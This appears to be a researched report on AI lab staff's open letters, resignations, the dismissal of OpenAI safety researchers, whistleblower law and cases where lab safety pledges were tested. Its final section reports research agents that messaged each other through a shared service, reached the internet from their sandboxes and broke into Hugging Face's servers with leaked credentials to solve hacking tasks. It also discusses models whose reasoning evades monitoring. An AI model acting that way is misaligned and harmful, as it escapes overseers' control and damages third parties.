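The best-known signers were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Anca Dragan, who runs AI safety and alignment at Google, and Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, also signed. SmarterX, an AI education company, later said DeepMind's Shane Legg had signed too. Neither Altman nor Hassabis was among the leaders at the top of the launch list, though both had recently called for an international body to set standards for frontier models.

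Many safety researchers signed, including Rohin Shah, Sebastian Farquhar and Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind; Saachi Jain and Bowen Baker of OpenAI; and Jan Leike and Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic. Recruiters, salespeople and engineers who train new models also signed, so the list is some of the best public evidence that concern about losing control of AI extends beyond the safety teams.

The signers' comments show how much they disagreed. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to automate AI research to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.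 John Schulman, now at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

Someone who signed therefore thinks the world should be able to slow AI down, but may not want to slow it down today. Gao and Sawyer would probably disagree about whether to do so now.

### What share of employees signed?

Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces, divided the number of signatures from each company, as of the evening of 28 July, by the number of people who list that company as their employer on LinkedIn. He got 9.8% for Anthropic (546 of 5,567), 3.3% for OpenAI (350 of 10,473) and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind (199 of 10,219).

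The Google figure depends almost entirely on whom one counts as a potential signer:

| Workforce | Employees | Share represented by 199 signatures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind only | About 4,000 | 5.0% |
| Trask's LinkedIn figure for Google and DeepMind | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All of Alphabet | Nearly 200,000 | 0.1% |

The first rate is about 50 times the last, although both count the same signatures. The first is too high, because the list gives most of these people's employer only as "Google" and some clearly work outside DeepMind, such as a security chief in Google's cloud business. If half of the 199 worked at DeepMind, the lab's rate would be about 2.5%. The last is also misleading, because most of Alphabet's employees have nothing to do with frontier AI and may never have heard of the statement.

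LinkedIn also seems to overstate the size of the labs. OpenAI was growing from about 4,500 employees towards 8,000, so its true signing rate in July was probably between 4.4% and 7.8%. Anthropic is well ahead of OpenAI in Trask's figures, but this could be partly because its chief executive had signed and OpenAI's had not.

Senior people were much more likely to sign than these averages suggest. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on well-known names, which would make sense because a chief scientist's signature attracts more attention than those of many engineers.

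### When executives sign too

*Pacing the Frontier* worked more like joint lobbying by companies and their staff than a typical employee letter putting pressure on management, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would "need to pace the rate of AI advancement", and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

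Google and Meta were less enthusiastic. Google said only that it was "committed to developing AI safely and securely to benefit society" (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Meta declined to comment to CNN (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). On the day of the launch, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

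Anthropic employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their boss, which takes little courage and might even help their careers. The 62 people who signed at Meta were contradicting their boss, so although there were far fewer of them, each signature is better evidence of a strongly held belief. The 13 people behind *A Right to Warn* took a larger risk still, since some of them were criticising a company they thought could punish them financially.

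Executives' signatures are useful for a different reason. Schulman wrote that the statement helps to establish "common knowledge", meaning that each lab knows the others are worried and knows that the others know this too. A chief scientist who wants to propose a joint slowdown no longer needs to fear being the only one. Staff can also quote the statement if their company later lobbies against the tools requested in it.

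Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected, "It is their company. They could just stop," according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers answer that if one lab stopped alone, less careful competitors would take the lead. This is a reasonable argument against a long unilateral pause, but it doesn't justify refusing measures that would slow a lab less, such as letting outsiders inspect its training runs.

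Some other critics suspected that the big labs wanted rules that would keep smaller competitors out, which is hard to test until someone proposes specific rules. Others asked why China would wait while American companies slowed down. The signers asked for an international effort for this reason, although they had no plan for getting China to join.

OpenAI also supported another letter that is in some tension with this one. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July and organised by Microsoft, argued against restricting models whose weights anyone can download. According to Willison, 235 companies signed it, and OpenAI joined late. A government could support both open models and pacing. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so the pace of frontier development will be harder to control as open models become more capable.

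### What governments and labs have done since

Five state legislators behind frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California soon took up the word "pacing". On 3 September 2026, they called on the labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) said that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The legislators appealed to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

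Nine days later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further than the July statement, whose signers had asked for the means to slow down at some point. Amodei wrote that labs must improve their models more slowly. Rather than halting training, he wanted labs to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and to have outside evaluators confirm that they had done so.

Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those problems directly, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed embedded evaluators at every lab, then coordination between companies in democratic countries, then agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first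 step without waiting for anyone else.

Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI also put off its stock market listing until at least 2027 while it continued its safety work. Hassabis wrote that "the direction is correct" but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. It was unclear whether competition law would allow rival companies to agree on how fast to develop AI.

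The July statement was only one influence on these decisions. Amodei said he changed his mind because of the recent acceleration of AI progress and the Hugging Face attack. Jacob Coxon, who had signed in July, resigned from Anthropic three days before the essay appeared, and his warning drew a lot of attention. The signers had given the companies' leaders a word they could agree on and shown that many of their staff would support them.

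The US government has mostly declined to do what the signers asked. It finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord, and Trump promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI, according to AP's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

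Under the accord, companies are to monitor their models during training and use, have internal teams check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have an independent board committee make sure problems are fixed. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". These checks could make labs safer, but none limits how fast a lab may develop AI.

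The international effort has made even less progress. The White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed. But Trump then rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI could improve itself, and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. He said Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, but he still considered a full stop neither feasible nor desirable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety by staying at the frontier also pushes its competitors to race towards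 superintelligence.

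## What staff say when they leave, are dismissed or stay

Open letters signed by hundreds of employees seldom describe anything that one of them saw. People who explain in their own words why they left or stayed at a lab can be more specific. Their accounts usually mix events they witnessed, such as a shortage of computing power, with conclusions about their managers' motives. They are more reliable about the events, because they can be as wrong as anyone about the motives.

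### Resignations from OpenAI in 2024

When Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024, he wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities. He knew both things first-hand. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, so it could have answered the first complaint with figures. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes his best-known remark, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This was a judgement about the whole company, and he had just fallen out with its leaders.

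Daniel Kokotajlo had left a month earlier because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. This was a prediction, and nothing he could have seen in 2024 would have proved it right or wrong. But he was willing to lose money over it, as he refused to promise never to criticise the company and expected to lose his shares as a result.

Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, left that October. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. His job had been to assess this, which gives his opinion some weight, but he didn't accuse OpenAI of breaking a particular promise. He wanted more independence, and cited restrictions on what he could publish as one reason for leaving.

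Rosie Campbell, who worked with Brundage, left the next month. She wrote that she was unsettled by changes at the company over the previous year and by the loss of so many people who had shaped its culture. Her account fits Hirschman's theory that the most worried people tend to leave first, and suggests that each departure gives the remaining critics another reason to leave.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

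Coxon worked on making models more capable through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and code. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026, reportedly because he thought it was more open about safety, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* He resigned in early September and said on X that neither company was acting responsibly.

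He said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the danger well but race anyway because they think no rival would be as careful if it got there first (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). If he is right, persuading more employees to worry about AI might change OpenAI but would do little at Anthropic, where most are already worried and keep building.

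Coxon could observe what his colleagues said and worked on, but he had to infer how deeply they had thought about the danger. He had far less time to form an impression of Anthropic than of OpenAI. He was also reacting partly to METR's public report on the Hugging Face attack, which came out days before he resigned. The report alarmed him, although it described OpenAI's models.

His complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure they are under, but did not call it fake. He had taken his concerns to his bosses at Anthropic and considered moving to a safety job there, but decided that even this would make him "complicit in the race". Carlsmith made the opposite decision, although both men thought Anthropic was doing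 something very dangerous.

Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, or become his to keep (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). He therefore had no financial reason to exaggerate how powerful the company's models were, a motive people often suspect when AI researchers issue warnings. He also said he was leaving the industry. New York's City Council invited him and representatives of the big AI companies to a hearing on 5 October about a package of AI safety bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

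This resignation was unusual because people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

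Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. He also said that employees worry more the more senior they are.

Hubinger and Marks are well placed to know what their colleagues believe and whether Anthropic has an alignment plan, so their agreement makes Coxon's description of the company much more credible. Hubinger also puts the probability of extinction at 10%, but nobody can observe that probability from inside a lab. Neither Hubinger nor Marks accepted Coxon's conclusion that he should leave.

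### People who think better of the labs

When John Schulman, Leike's successor, left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, he said he wasn't leaving for lack of support, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment. This is hard to reconcile with Leike's complaint three months earlier about support for the same research. OpenAI may have increased its support after Leike embarrassed it, or Schulman may have wanted to leave politely.

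Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's coding agent, left on good terms in 2025. He wrote that safety was more of a concern inside the company than its critics imagine, but that most of the work he saw dealt with practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and bioweapons. He didn't think scenarios such as an intelligence explosion were the focus, so his account and Kokotajlo's could both be accurate.

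The most surprising praise for OpenAI comes from three safety researchers it had just dismissed. In their October 2026 letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that until the week they lost their jobs they could disagree openly and were encouraged to consult outside experts. People rarely flatter an employer they have a grievance against, so this is good evidence that some safety staff felt free to object. However, the praise also supported their argument that OpenAI should return to its earlier habits.

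Employees can be free to object and still have no effect. The New York Times reported that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which members of Congress repeated this account. If it is accurate, the employees could take their concern to executives, but the executives would not accept a delay to address it.

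Zico Kolter testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI about his committee's requests for delays. His account is more credible than the same account in an interview, because lying under oath is a crime and the other side's lawyers can question witnesses. But Kolter is a director who oversees the safety staff from outside, so he can't say from experience what happens to an employee who asks for a delay.

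### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three unusually prominent staff members, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led the joint paper on chain-of-thought monitorability. Wang had contributed to it and had coined the term "pacing".

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason each says OpenAI gave | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Monitoring models' reasoning; main technical contact for METR's inquiry | He communicated with METR in the wrong way | Talking to METR was his job |
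| Balesni | Testing models for misalignment; seeking limits on unmonitorable designs across companies | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared OpenAI's intellectual property |
| Wang | Co-leading the programme of safety cases | She opened an executive's email | She opened it by accident and reported it |

The dispute began during the summer, when staff at several companies were discussing designs for future models that would let them reason for longer without writing their thoughts down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid these designs. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account carried by Hindustan Times, Balesni posted a link to the draft in an internal OpenAI channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

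By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, got permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and removed company secrets before sharing it with him.

Korbak was meanwhile helping METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the records. Mia Glaese, who oversees research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. He and Greenblatt communicated through OpenAI's own system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

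On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including the three researchers, whom they asked to unlock their personal phones.

Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source and asked to see the three researchers' chats with him. Some of the chats were set to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the site, and the three say they weren't its source either.

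### What each side says

Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, with no details of what he had said or when. He believes he was really dismissed for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models. Balesni said the stated reason for the dismissals was a pretext. He later said part of him hoped the cause was only a badly run investigation, combined with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer (The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*).

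Wang says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email so that she could help with recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but nobody did. Her phone mixed the executive's messages with hers, and in September she opened a sensitive one by mistake. By her account in Financial Express, she told the executive at once and asked IT again to remove the access.

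OpenAI said that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement of 9 October, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, it referred to a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the company told NPR the three had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

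OpenAI's explanation leaves the specific charges unclear. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox. OpenAI may have objected to what Wang did with the email, but it hasn't said so publicly, and Wang says she didn't share it with anyone.

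The company denies retaliation. It said it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it had supported the three researchers in voicing their views.

Both sides therefore agree that the researchers had criticised OpenAI's direction openly and for some time, that they dealt with outside safety organisations as part of their work, and that the dismissals followed a security investigation. The public doesn't know what information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled, who received it, or which written rules they broke. It also isn't clear whether other employees had used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs. Knowing that would be one of the best ways to tell whether OpenAI singled out its critics.

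The leak concerned the subject Korbak and Balesni had been campaigning on. An honest investigator would have suspected them early for that reason, and a manager who wanted to be rid of them would have found the leak convenient. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use the deleted messages to show whether secrets left the company. Korbak describes disappearing messages as basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is plausible, but a company looking for a leak will still notice that records are missing.

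In an earlier, similar case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that almost nobody could prove a dismissal like hers was retaliation, and that her former colleagues will decide for themselves why she was dismissed.

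The same may be true of the October dismissals, whatever OpenAI's motive was. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. His account is secondhand and he has a stake in the matter, but the fear would be reasonable, because employees who don't know which conduct got the three dismissed can't be sure of avoiding it.

### What the letter asked for, and what followed

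The three researchers addressed their letter to three oversight bodies, the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They also asked it to stop developing models in ways that make the models' reasoning harder to monitor, protect open discussion, and write clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

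OpenAI's leaders said they strongly agreed with these recommendations. The researchers had feared that the company would use the dismissals to abandon outside assessment, but on 16 November it announced agreements with four outside assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised, and by December one of the four, Apollo Research, was publicly complaining about the access (Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026)). OpenAI does not appear to have published the rules that the letter asked for, although that would be much easier than opening its training runs to outsiders.

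On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about what they called the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and for a promise that it would not dismiss employees for sharing safety information. They asked for a reply by 13 November, but none appears to have become public by early December.

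Those members were in the minority and couldn't force OpenAI to answer. Five days after they wrote, Democrats won majorities in both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. The chairs can issue subpoenas from January, but they haven't said whether they will pursue this case.

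### Shares in exchange for silence

Until May 2024, OpenAI had a stronger way of keeping former staff quiet. People who left risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Sayidali and colleagues report that Kokotajlo had nearly $2 million at stake when he refused to sign. OpenAI backed down after journalists wrote about the terms.

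OpenAI says it voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees that month and then changed its documents. In July, OpenAI whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, that the company's agreements could also have penalised staff for going to federal regulators. Republican senator Chuck Grassley asked for proof that OpenAI had fixed the problem, but he hadn't received the documents when Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024) appeared in August.

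Now that OpenAI has withdrawn these terms, former employees can call the company reckless without losing money. But if their reason is that an unreleased model failed a particular test, a confidentiality agreement may still prevent them from saying so. This helps to explain why public warnings from former staff are often vague, and it means that a vague warning may still be based on specific evidence.

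### What the law protects

OpenAI says its whistleblower policy protects employees who take concerns to any government agency. But a company can change its policy, and an employee who relies on one needs to know whether a court would enforce it.

California's SB 53 bars labs from punishing a covered employee, broadly one who manages the risk of critical safety incidents, for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the danger exists and reports it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate it.

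Large labs must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell their directors about the reports at least once a quarter. Otherwise, part-time directors at a company like OpenAI would depend on executives for bad news.

Suppose Maya tests models for biological risks at a large lab in California, and her friend Tom sells the lab's products. Protection would depend on what they reported and to whom:

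| Report | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the attorney general that the lab skipped a test its published framework requires | Protected | Protected |
| Telling a manager that a model could help an amateur spread a deadly virus, though the lab has broken no law | Protected | Probably not protected |
| Telling a manager that next year's models may reason in ways nobody can read | Uncertain | Probably not protected |
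| Telling a nonprofit or a journalist any of these things | Not protected by SB 53 | Not protected by SB 53 |

Tom is protected in the first case because a lab that ignores its own published framework breaks the law, and California protects any employee who reports a violation. Maya's protection is uncertain for her third report because unreadable reasoning makes other dangers harder to catch but isn't a specific danger itself. Her report resembles the concern that Korbak and Balesni raised at OpenAI. The last row is also relevant to them, because SB 53 doesn't cover conversations with outside evaluators, even when they are part of an employee's job.

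If Maya loses her job after a protected report, she has to show that the report contributed to the decision. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate reason. This rule is fairly generous to employees. A lawsuit under it could also force OpenAI to produce the evidence it has kept private, but none of the three researchers appears to have sued by early December.

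No federal law deals specifically with AI whistleblowers. Sayidali and colleagues note that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations, which doesn't help when the danger breaks no law. Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would fill part of this gap by protecting current and former employees and contractors who report a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. Grassley tried to hurry it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

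Another pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress passes it, the act could strengthen or weaken Maya's protection, depending on what the final text says about employees.

The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026, is broader in one respect, because it can protect someone who goes public when the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But it mainly helps people who work in the EU, and many of DeepMind's safety staff are in London. British law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. It sets stricter conditions for telling outsiders than for telling an employer. If Tom worked at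 DeepMind's London office, he could be better protected when he warned his manager about the virus than he would be in California.

### Who speaks and who keeps quiet

People who resign in protest aren't typical of a lab's staff, and some differed from their colleagues long before they resigned. Transformer reports that Leike, Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and Cullen O'Keefe, a policy researcher, appear not to have signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, which nearly all their colleagues signed. All four had left by May 2024. Their later opinions of OpenAI are therefore weak evidence of what those colleagues thought, though the four might still have been right about the company.

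Staff who leave have their own interests. Some join a competitor, and others become professional critics, whose job includes giving dramatic warnings. Giving up money is evidence that a person's warning is sincere, but it doesn't make the warning more accurate. Coxon may be honest about his fears and still be wrong about how carefully Anthropic would handle superintelligence.

Employees who stay have stronger reasons to be discreet. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation of nearly $2 trillion and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion. Staff who own shares at either company could lose a lot of money if the public stopped trusting it. They also need their managers' goodwill to get computing power and interesting work. Someone who privately agrees with Leike may say nothing for years, and outsiders would assume that person is content.

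Hubinger is a partial exception, because he warned of extinction while keeping his job. This probably did him little harm at Anthropic, whose chief executive talks about similar dangers. Admitting that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence was riskier, because it concerned the company's own work shortly before a stock market listing. An OpenAI employee who wrote the same thing after October 2026 would have taken a greater risk.

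In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that objecting from inside and resigning in public are more effective than people think, because companies worry that their staff will come to see them as the villains and go elsewhere. Wiblin made this argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast, but the organisation's career guide is much less optimistic about complaints and resignations.

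The end of OpenAI's non-disparagement terms is a good example for Wiblin's side, but OpenAI gave up almost nothing by making the change, and it didn't delay any of the company's models.

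## Cases in which a safety commitment was tested

In six cases since 2023, OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had made a safety promise, or publicly adopted a safety practice, that later conflicted with something else the company wanted. Outsiders can compare what each company said with what it did, but they usually know much less about what the safety staff were doing at the time.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

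In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to controlling superintelligent AI, and set up the Superalignment team to do the work. It closed the team ten months later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that half a dozen people familiar with its work said the team never received anything close to 20%.

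The wording made the promise hard to check. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and given the team one unit in its first year, it would have been far behind on the first reading, behind on the second and roughly on schedule on the third.

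The words "to date" tied the pledge to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If that computing power later grew tenfold, the pledged 20% would be only 2% of the new total.

Other OpenAI researchers wanted the same chips. The company set computing budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for more in between. According to Kahn, managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

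Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led the team but couldn't allocate chips to it. Five sources said the team's chip shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then stopped coming to work. Sources said he had been the only member with enough influence to argue for the team's share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, which would mean that support from Sutskever, a co-founder, hadn't been enough to prevent it.

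The team published research that December on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said a lack of chips held back more ambitious projects. A summary on daily.dev, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, says that a New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2%. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published its own figure. The pledge had more than three years left to run when OpenAI closed the team. The company may have used the remainder for similar research elsewhere in the company, but outsiders can't tell without figures.

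### A week to test GPT-4o

In July 2023 OpenAI and six other companies promised the White House that they would test their models for safety before releasing them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework added tests for catastrophic risks that December. GPT-4o, launched on 13 May 2024, was the first major model to go through them.

The Washington Post reported two months later that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date in advance and that staff had squeezed the new tests into a single week. The company had invited employees to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the Preparedness team told the newspaper that the tests were sufficient but that this wasn't the best way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

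OpenAI had promised to test GPT-4o but hadn't said how long testing should take, so it could rush the tests without breaking its promise. In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that staff had relied on incomplete data, and that an analysis after the launch had found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's report on GPT-4o rated its persuasiveness as medium, which was low enough for release. The company stood by its assessment, and in April 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion under the framework.

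The safety staff tested GPT-4o, but they apparently couldn't change its launch date. Some of them, or people close to them, later complained to journalists. The complaints didn't affect GPT-4o's release, but they may have made it more embarrassing for OpenAI to rush the next model.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish a report on the abilities, limits and safety testing of every significant new model. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the best models in the world, without such a report. Although the public could already use the model, a Google product executive said that the release was experimental and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available.

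Google published a short document on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Critics complained that it contained little about dangerous capabilities, and Google published a fuller version at the end of the month. Its later documentation disclosed, after people had been using the model for weeks, that the model had reached the early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, which meant it was approaching a dangerous level of capability. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul.

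The safety staff's part in this is unknown. They may have finished their tests on time and waited for someone else to approve publication, or they may have needed longer than the launch schedule allowed. Google hasn't said which explanation is right.

Google has since become more thorough. In October 2026 it published a 217-page safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, according to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. He welcomed the length but found that the report often concentrated on the wrong details, and that Google sometimes compared Argon with whichever older model made Argon look better.

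### Anthropic withdraws its promise to stop

From September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise to stop training more powerful models if the company couldn't make them safe enough. This was the clearest promise by any leading lab about when it would stop, and Anthropic meant to keep it even if competitors carried on. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026.

Anthropic explained the change by arguing that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also said that telling whether a model had crossed a threshold had been harder than expected, and that some security measures for very powerful models were probably more than any single company could manage. It had hoped that governments would turn policies like its own into rules for everyone, but few had. In the new version, Anthropic separates what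 it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals.

These are serious arguments, but the competition behind them was easy to foresee in 2023, and a promise to stop is only useful if it holds when the lab has a lot to lose by stopping. The list of goals is also a weak replacement. Months later, Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that the list contained no goal for alignment.

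Anthropic keeps some promises even when they cost it money. In the same month, it refused the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government retaliated. One difference from the promises it dropped is that Anthropic could keep its military limits without falling behind competitors in building better models.

Safety-minded staff helped make the change. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the policy at Anthropic, publicly defended the new version. Some of the safety staff had concluded that the strict rule was a mistake, though an outsider might have expected them to defend it against the executives. They may have been right, or they may have adapted to the company's interests. It is hard to tell from their public arguments, which would be the same in both cases.

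### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. Copies of these models, called agents, worked inside sandboxes, which are isolated computers meant to limit what an agent can affect. Most were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal service.

In mid-May an agent left a note on that service asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents began leaving messages too, and some found a way to reach the internet through the service, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. Security staff fixed the holes they knew about and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the messages. The leaders handling the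 problem didn't realise what the agents had been doing, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.

Within days the agents were exchanging messages again. They were working on a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these (22%), but this group made up 93% of the tasks discussed in the messages. Agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere. They found login details that users of Hugging Face had accidentally exposed, and used them along with unknown security flaws to break into Hugging Face's servers.

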